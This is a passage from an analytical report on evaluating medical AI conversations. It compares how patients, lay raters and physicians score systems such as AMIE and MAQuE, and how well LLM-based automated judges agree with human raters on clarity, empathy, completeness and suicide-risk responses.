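Part of the gap may arise because the physicians' score was the median of three, which removes a single harsh score, while each patient's score was used on its own. If each physician independently gave the top score 80% of the time, the median would be the top score about 90% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show that patients are stricter judges in general.

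The patients' and physicians' rating forms also worded some qualities differently. For addressing the patient's concerns, the patients' top score required AMIE to do so "perfectly", while the physicians' required it to seek, acknowledge and try to address them. But the two forms described welfare in almost the same words, and the physicians were more generous there too.

The physicians had other reasons to be generous. All eight panelists co-wrote the paper, and they were reading about other people's problems. They may also have been comparing AMIE with the rushed histories doctors often take, as Brodeur and colleagues suggest. Patients could compare it with what they had hoped for from the conversation.

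Expertise is therefore only one of several differences between the groups. A future study could separate some of these differences by having lay raters read the same transcripts. If lay raters also scored AMIE higher than the patients did, the likely reason would be that reading a conversation is different from taking part in it. If their scores were similar to the patients', medical training or the physicians' connection to the project would be a better explanation.

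Physicians rated AMIE's clarity even higher, giving it the top score for how clearly it explained medical information in all 95 conversations they judged. Because the study tested only one AI, it shows that patients and physicians gave different scores, but it can't show whether they would prefer different AIs.

Patients also had doubts about subjects that weren't on the physicians' form. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors playing patients in earlier tests had rated AMIE higher for trust, but like lay raters, they had no private medical information of their own at stake.

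### Whether AI's lead over doctors depends on who is rating

Many studies have compared AI's written replies with doctors' replies, some using clinicians as raters and others using patients. Richter, Buszello and colleagues reviewed ten of them in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026). Eight measured empathy, and in most of these the raters found the AI more empathetic. Across the four studies with data suitable for pooling, the AI led by an average of 1.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60).

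Both expert and lay raters found ChatGPT more empathetic than physicians. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians called 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. In a German study by Armbruster and colleagues, 64 patients gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70. Richter and colleagues conclude that the effect persists when laypeople replace experts as raters.

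This is reasonable evidence that the winner stays the same whatever the raters' expertise, at least for the empathy of written replies. It is weak evidence on whether the size of the gap changes. Richter and colleagues didn't formally compare results by type of rater, and their pooled figure doesn't include the study by Ayers and colleagues.

Studies with the same kind of rater also differ too much for such a comparison to work. ChatGPT's lead among the German patients was 37% of the scale's range. In an Italian study of 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, its lead over neurologists was 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, or about 3% of the range. Patients did the rating in both studies, but the questions, doctors and scales differed, and any of these differences could easily hide an effect of expertise.

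In a Chinese study of questions about autism, the same evaluators favored ChatGPT or the physicians depending on what they were asked to judge. They gave ChatGPT the highest scores for empathy but rated the physicians' answers as more useful (3.54 against 3.40). They also preferred the physicians' answers overall, choosing them 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%. If one group had rated empathy and another usefulness, the result would have looked like a disagreement between the groups.

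The German study comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise, because patients and physicians judged the same answers. Both groups found ChatGPT more empathetic than the human experts. The physicians also marked a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, while the patients rated those answers as useful. Richter and colleagues don't give the physicians' empathy scores, so their review doesn't show whether the empathy gap was the same size for both groups.

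### A design that isolates expertise

A study of how expertise affects ratings should have every group answer the same questions about the same conversations, on the same scale. Afolabi and colleagues could have done this with only a small change, by asking the physicians to rate ease of understanding as well and the lay raters to rate accuracy.

Lay raters can't judge accuracy well, but asking them about it measures how far off they are. If they rank three models for accuracy in the same order as physicians do, they could tell from the text this time which models were more accurate. If they rank the models by fluency instead, the developer has evidence against using lay ratings of trust or quality as a substitute for measuring accuracy. The form should include an "I can't tell" option so that raters don't have to guess.

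Clinicians should rate separately how clear the text is to them and how clear they think it would be to a patient. Lay raters answer only the first question, and the developer can use their scores to check the clinicians' predictions about patients. If one question covers both, the developer can't tell whether a high score means that a clinician understood the text or expected patients to.

The order of the questions matters too. A physician who has just noticed that an AI failed to ask about chest pain may rate its clarity lower out of annoyance. All raters should therefore score clarity and empathy before they answer questions about accuracy and safety.

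Even when they answer the same questions, physicians differ from most lay raters in more than medical knowledge. They have spent longer in education and probably read faster. Adding a group of teachers or lawyers would help separate the effects of general education and medical training. If this group rates clarity as physicians do, general education explains the difference from other lay raters better than medical training does. Patients differ from all these groups because they have a personal stake in the answer. A small study can't include every group, so the developer should choose the ones most relevant to the decision. For a question about clarity, these are usually lay raters who resemble the patients, some actual patients and a few clinicians.

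The analysis should directly compare the gap physicians see between two AIs with the gap lay raters see. Suppose physicians rate AI A 0.40 points above AI B and lay raters rate it 0.25 points above, each with a margin of error of 0.30. Only the physicians' gap is statistically significant, but the two gaps differ by just 0.15, and if the two results are independent, the margin of error for that difference is about 0.42. The data are therefore compatible with both groups seeing the same gap, and they do not show that only physicians could tell the AIs apart. Using the same conversations for both groups usually reduces the margin of error for the difference, because an unusually clear conversation then raises both groups' scores.

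MAQuE's comparisons would suit this design. Gong and colleagues used only lay raters, so nobody knows whether clinicians would have chosen the same winners. The team could show clinicians the same pairs of question histories and have them mark Left, Tie or Right. A rater's strictness hardly affects such choices, so the results would show fairly directly whether the winner changes. UltraMedical would be the most interesting case because it had the highest empathy score in the benchmark but poor diagnostic results. Clinicians might find its warmth less convincing if they noticed what it had failed to ask.

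### Reporting results by group

A developer should report each group's scores separately and never pool them, because a pooled average depends on how many people from each group took part.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Physicians | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Pooled: 10 lay raters and 5 physicians | 4.27 | 4.20 |
| Pooled: 5 lay raters and 10 physicians | 4.13 | 4.40 |

The winner changes between the last two rows even though every rater's opinion stays the same. MediClear's overall score of 4.76 has a related problem. It appears to describe ten people, half with medical backgrounds, but nearly all the ratings seem to have come from the non-medical group. Reporting the number of people and ratings in each group would have made this obvious.

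Results should also be reported separately for each question. Averaging actionability, ease of understanding and trust would have hidden the most useful finding in Afolabi and colleagues' study, that the model with the clearest next steps was also the hardest to understand.

For each group of raters, the report should give the exact question, the scale labels, and whether the raters took part in the conversation or only read it. It should also disclose any connection between the raters and the developer, and explain how the researchers combined the scores, because the median of three physicians' scores isn't equivalent to a single patient's score. Readers can then judge whether something other than expertise might explain a difference between groups.

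Researchers should state whose ratings support each claim. "ChatGPT gave better answers" is too broad for the results in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. A more accurate version is "Five physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as the most accurate and complete, while ten young, well-educated lay raters found Gemini's the easiest to understand." A developer who reads this version will know that ChatGPT's wording needs work and that nobody has yet tested it on older patients.

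If groups of raters disagree about the same question, the choice of whose judgement to use should depend on what the developer wants to claim. Physicians who find a question clear can't overrule lay raters who find it confusing, because the question is meant for people like the lay raters. The clinicians' judgement should count on whether the AI left out a necessary warning, even if every lay rater was satisfied.

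## Using lay ratings to check an automated judge

Having people score a large benchmark is too slow and expensive, so a developer can have them rate a small sample of conversations and compare their ratings with a language model's scores for the same sample. If the two match well enough, the model scores the rest alone. In MAQuE, seven lay raters judged 208 conversations. If each of the 11 models that Gong and colleagues tested interviewed all 2,824 simulated patients, GPT-4o-Mini scored about 31,000 conversations, roughly 150 times as many.

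Anything the raters overlook can therefore affect the whole benchmark. If all seven know the word "hypertension", a judge that treats it as clear will match their ratings and then give high clarity scores to thousands of conversations that would confuse many patients. The mistake could also affect new models, because Gong and colleagues suggest that developers could use MAQuE's scores as training rewards. Those scores would give a model no extra reward for writing "high blood pressure" instead.

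### MAQuE's four correlations

The table shows how closely GPT-4o-Mini's scores matched the lay raters' judgements. The paper doesn't state whether each data point was a conversation, a pair of conversations or a model's average, so the last two columns give 95% confidence intervals under two of these possibilities.

| Quality | Correlation | If the points were four model averages | If they were 208 independent conversations |
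|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.92 | −0.38 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.85 | −0.62 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Clarity | 0.66 | −0.82 to 0.99 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| Empathy | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

Gong and colleagues describe all four results as strong consistency. But the correlation was weakest for clarity (0.66), which people without medical training were best placed to judge. At that level, the automated scores account for only about 44% of the variation in the lay judgements.

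With 208 independent conversations, 0.66 would be a fairly precise estimate of a moderate match, though the true precision would be lower because conversations by the same model resemble one another. If there were only four averages, 0.66 would be compatible with almost any level of agreement, and the judge could even tend to rank the models in the wrong order.

The empathy correlation of 0.99 suggests that each data point was a model's average score. Noise in either set of scores limits the correlation, so reaching 0.99 would require human ratings with a reliability of about 0.99. That is hardly plausible for single conversations judged by at most seven people, but possible for averages over about 50 conversations per model.

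A correlation computed from four models' average scores can come almost entirely from one outlier. On the full benchmark, UltraMedical scored 0.88 for empathy, while the other three models in the human check scored between 0.43 and 0.54. If the lay raters had found UltraMedical the warmest and seen no difference between the other three, the correlation with those scores would still have been 0.97. So the empathy correlation may show little more than that the judge and the raters both rated UltraMedical the warmest.

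No model stood out like this for clarity, where the four scores ranged only from 0.59 to 0.75. GPT-4o-Mini may be a poor judge of clarity, or the four models may have been too similar for the raters and the judge to rank them consistently. Having people rate all 11 models would have been more informative than collecting more conversations from the same four. With 11 averages, the interval around 0.66 would run from 0.11 to 0.90, which is still wide but excludes zero.

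A correlation and the lay raters' choices between pairs of conversations also can't show whether the judge is too generous overall. The human check therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o's clarity score of 0.79 means its questions are clear to lay people.

Gong and colleagues report no human check of coverage (the share of facts the AI brought out) or relevance (how pertinent its questions were). These are more medical than the other qualities, and the same model scores them. The published instructions for scoring relevance repeat those for coverage almost word for word, although the two are supposed to measure different things. This may be a copying mistake in the appendix, but readers have no human ratings to check the relevance scores against. The high correlation for empathy doesn't show that the model scores these two qualities well, because it may rate warmth accurately and still be wrong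 about whether a question helps with a diagnosis.

### Shared taste or shared blindness

Lay people may agree with an automated judge more than specialists do. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions or requests about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered each one, and GPT-4 judged which answer was better, both with and without being told to judge as an expert. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists also chose between the answers in their own fields, as did ten lay users per field. All these models are now well out of date.

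| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users and GPT-4 as an "expert" | 76% | 76% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 as an "expert" | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, so the specialists' agreement with GPT-4 was not impressive. But the difference between specialists and lay users is less certain than it looks. Every percentage involving GPT-4 corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 25, which suggests that the researchers compared its choice with one overall choice per group. If so, lay users agreed with GPT-4 on four more questions than the dietitians did and five more than the psychologists did. Either gap could be due to chance, and the two combined are only just statistically significant.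 Szymanski and colleagues report much stronger significance, which would be justified only if each person's choices counted as separate evidence.

If the gap is real, there are two explanations. The first, which Szymanski and colleagues favour, is that developers tune language models on the preferences of people who are mostly not specialists, so a model's ratings may reflect lay preferences.

The other is that lay users and the judge overlook the same errors. GPT-4's written reasons often repeated details from the answers and missed problems that specialists considered harmful. One psychologist objected to an answer that gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. Many lay users would probably miss this too, but the study can't confirm it because it asked them only which answer was better overall.

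A developer could separate the two explanations by looking at pairs of answers in which specialists have found a harmful error in one. If lay users and the judge both tend to choose the harmful answer, they are missing the same errors. If they agree mainly on pairs where both answers are sound, their preferences are similar.

Both explanations could be true, and their importance depends on what is being scored. An automated judge's clarity scores should match lay people's taste, since the text is for them, but the same 80% agreement gives no reassurance about a safety score.

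GPT-4 also often rated more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists preferred short, simple answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client. They agreed on which answer was clearer 55% of the time in dietetics and 70% in mental health. Telling GPT-4 to judge as a psychologist lowered agreement in mental health to 40%, although each figure seems to come from only about ten questions. A preference for detail might explain some of MAQuE's weak result for clarity, but MAQuE's instructions tell the judge to reward concise wording.

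Automated judges can match lay preferences fairly well in other settings. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025), a panel of language models came close to matching lay people's choices between summaries of biomedical research. Those people chose the summary they preferred, and their preference may depend on more than clarity.

### Who sets the standard for empathy

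Experts in communication and ordinary readers can disagree about empathy, so an automated judge that matches one group may not match the other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, three language models and a varying number of crowd workers answered the same 21 questions, each covering 50 of the conversations.

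The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Median agreement across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) summarizes this by describing AI models as much better judges than non-experts.

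That description is fair if the experts are right. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In nearly half the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. An expert might recognise "we all wish things were different" as brushing someone off, while a crowd worker might give the writer credit for trying.

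But the people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. They had rated the replies themselves on nine of the questions, such as how much a reply made them feel understood. The crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

Kumar and colleagues warn that support-seekers and crowd workers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make them seem to agree. Weighted kappa can't rule this out, because it falls when one group is stricter than the other, even if both rank the replies in the same order. A correlation would show whether the crowd workers gave higher ratings to the same replies as the support-seekers did. It would also help to know how closely Gemini's ratings matched the support-seekers', which the researchers don't report.

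Who should check the judge depends on what the empathy score is meant to measure. If a developer wants to know whether an AI follows good practice, such as acknowledging a feeling before moving on, experts should check it. MAQuE treats empathy as part of the patient's experience, so patients are the best check and analogue patients are a reasonable substitute. Kumar and colleagues' conversations were not medical, however, and people may want something different from a doctor than from a sympathetic stranger.

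The study gives another reason to doubt that MAQuE's 0.99 came from single conversations. Gemini and the crowd had a median kappa of about 0.30, and their kappa was 0.00 on whether replies showed an understanding of the other person's feelings. Agreement was also low on whether replies were easy to understand, with a kappa of 0.30 between Gemini and the crowd and between 0.11 and 0.41 for pairs of experts. If most replies were easy to read, there may have been too little difference between them for raters to agree about, but a developer still shouldn't assume that clarity is easy to automate because it sounds simple.

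### When the judge and the lay raters both miss an omission

Automated judges have done poorly at spotting incomplete medical answers, which lay raters can't be expected to catch either. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* compared three language models' judgments with those of clinicians on two sets of answers to patients' questions. The models scored completeness using checklists or rating scales that varied in detail.

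The main measure was the AUC, here the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer worse than a randomly chosen complete one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scoring an AUC of 1. The three models got between 0.49 and 0.66. Using them to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would have saved clinicians almost no work, because they would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

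Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they identified the same main omission only 24.6% of the time and raised entirely different concerns 30.2% of the time. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve an answer could easily fix the wrong problem.

Giving a judge worked examples could make it look better than it was. With one rating scale, examples raised the share of incomplete answers that GPT-5 Mini caught from 39% to 57%, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The judge was stricter, but no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

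The models were Llama 3.3, a medical version of Llama and GPT-5 Mini, and the best current models may do considerably better. The standard was also imperfect, because GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer in the larger set met the criteria that clinicians had written. The smaller set used clinicians' own judgements, and no AUC there was above 0.56.

Comparing such a judge with lay raters could hide the problem. Suppose 30 of 100 interviews are unsafe because they lack a necessary question. The lay raters call five interviews incomplete, and the judge calls five different ones incomplete. They agree on 90 of the 100, which looks excellent. But even if all ten of those interviews are incomplete, both the raters and the judge missed the other 20 unsafe ones.

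### A suicide-risk judge checked by clinicians

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, shows how much we can learn when the right people check an automated judge. One language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot replies, and another model judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, directed the person to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

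*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a first check of the judge by 15 mental health clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a later version, in which six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. In the later figures, the judge is GPT-4o. The wording of the worst rating changed from "actively damaging" to "high potential for harm", so the row for that rating is only roughly comparable.

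| | First check | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of clinicians who gave the same rating | 43% | 83% |
| Judge's ratings that were "best practice" | 88% | 28% |
| Clinicians' ratings that were "best practice" | 46% | 31% |
| Judge's ratings that were the worst possible | 0% | 22% |
| Clinicians' ratings that were the worst possible | 7% | 24% |

The first judge was far too lenient and never gave the worst rating. It agreed with the clinicians most on whether the chatbot was supportive and least on whether it had asked properly about suicide, so lay raters impressed by kind replies might have approved the judge.

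The first check also showed that the clinicians disagreed with one another more often than not. No judge could have matched them all, so the team had to improve the human ratings before it could test the judge properly. It rewrote the scoring guide, trained the clinicians to use a form with 30 specific items, and gave the judge the same items.

In the later check, Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between clinicians was 0.77. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, but a majority view is less erratic than one person's, so the higher figure doesn't make GPT-4o a better judge than a clinician. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

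A judge with a good overall score can still make dangerous mistakes. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tested as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially harmful. Each model was also very consistent when it judged the same conversations again, with an alpha of at least 0.92, so running a judge several times will not remove most of its errors.

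All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which develops VERA-MH, and the researchers also work for the company and own shares in it. Clinicians trained elsewhere might agree less with one another and with the judge. The six clinicians also rated only simulated conversations. People who have been suicidal could also judge whether a reply feels supportive, and their ratings would be a useful addition to the clinicians'.

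### Matching each score to its validators

A developer should list every score the automated judge will produce and decide who is competent to check each one. For a benchmark like MAQuE, the list might look like this.

| Score | Who should check it | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Lay raters who resemble the patients | Rate the questions, and restate or answer a sample of them |
| Empathy | Patients, or analogue patients | Rate how the conversation would make them feel |
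| Coherence | Lay raters | Mark repeated questions and contradictions |
| Adherence | Lay raters, with clinicians for doubtful cases | Check each written rule, such as not offering a diagnosis |
| Coverage | Lay raters, with clinicians for doubtful cases | Check which listed facts the patient revealed |
| Relevance | Clinicians | Judge whether each question helps with the diagnosis |
| Safety | Clinicians | Check for required questions and look for other errors |

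Coverage may look too medical for lay raters, but like checking an interview against a list of required questions, it mostly takes careful reading.

The lay raters should agree reasonably well with one another before anyone compares them with the judge. Their rate of agreement is also a fair target for the judge. If two lay raters choose the same AI as clearer only 65% of the time, a judge that agrees with a lay rater 65% of the time is doing about as well as another lay rater would. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues report how often their lay raters agreed, so readers can't make this comparison.

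Next, the developer should make the judge's question as narrow as the task allows. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked automated judges on tasks such as finding a diagnosis in a list. At least 95% of the items each judge picked out were correct, and each judge found at least 96% of the items it should have found. By contrast, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes an earlier mental health study in which automated judges agreed very little with people, and suggests that a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may have caused the disagreement.

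An automated judge's performance also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that automated judges were better at recognising explicit harms, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that agreement varied widely between tasks. A developer therefore can't rely on a good result from another study, or even from another score in the same benchmark.

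Using several automated judges doesn't replace checking them against lay ratings. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 for the best single judge in the study of replies to people with psychosis, and 0.74 for a panel of judges. Averaging also does harm if one judge regularly detects dangers that the others miss, because their scores outweigh its score. It does equal harm if one judge regularly misses dangers and pulls the average up.

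The sample that people check should include several models of similar quality, since benchmark users care about those comparisons. It should exclude any conversations the developer used to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge may match people's ratings on those conversations but do worse on new ones.

The developer should report how many people, conversations and models contributed to each figure, and whether the figure compares single conversations or averages. A judge, like human raters, can be erratic on single conversations and still rank models well. For clarity and empathy, the developer should also have people score some conversations on the judge's own scale to check whether the judge scores too high. For safety, the most important figure is the share of clinicians' serious concerns that the judge missed.

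The developer should repeat the check after changing the judge, its instructions or the kind of AI it scores. A judge that works well on older chatbots may be less accurate on newer ones. In VERA-MH, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, a newer model. The samples were small, and GPT-4o may be better at judging its own replies, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations.

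If nobody competent has checked a score, the developer should label it as unvalidated and leave it out of any overall average. In MAQuE, that would apply to the coverage and relevance scores until someone compares them with human judgements. The clarity score has been checked, but a developer choosing between two models with similar clarity scores should have lay raters compare the models' questions directly.
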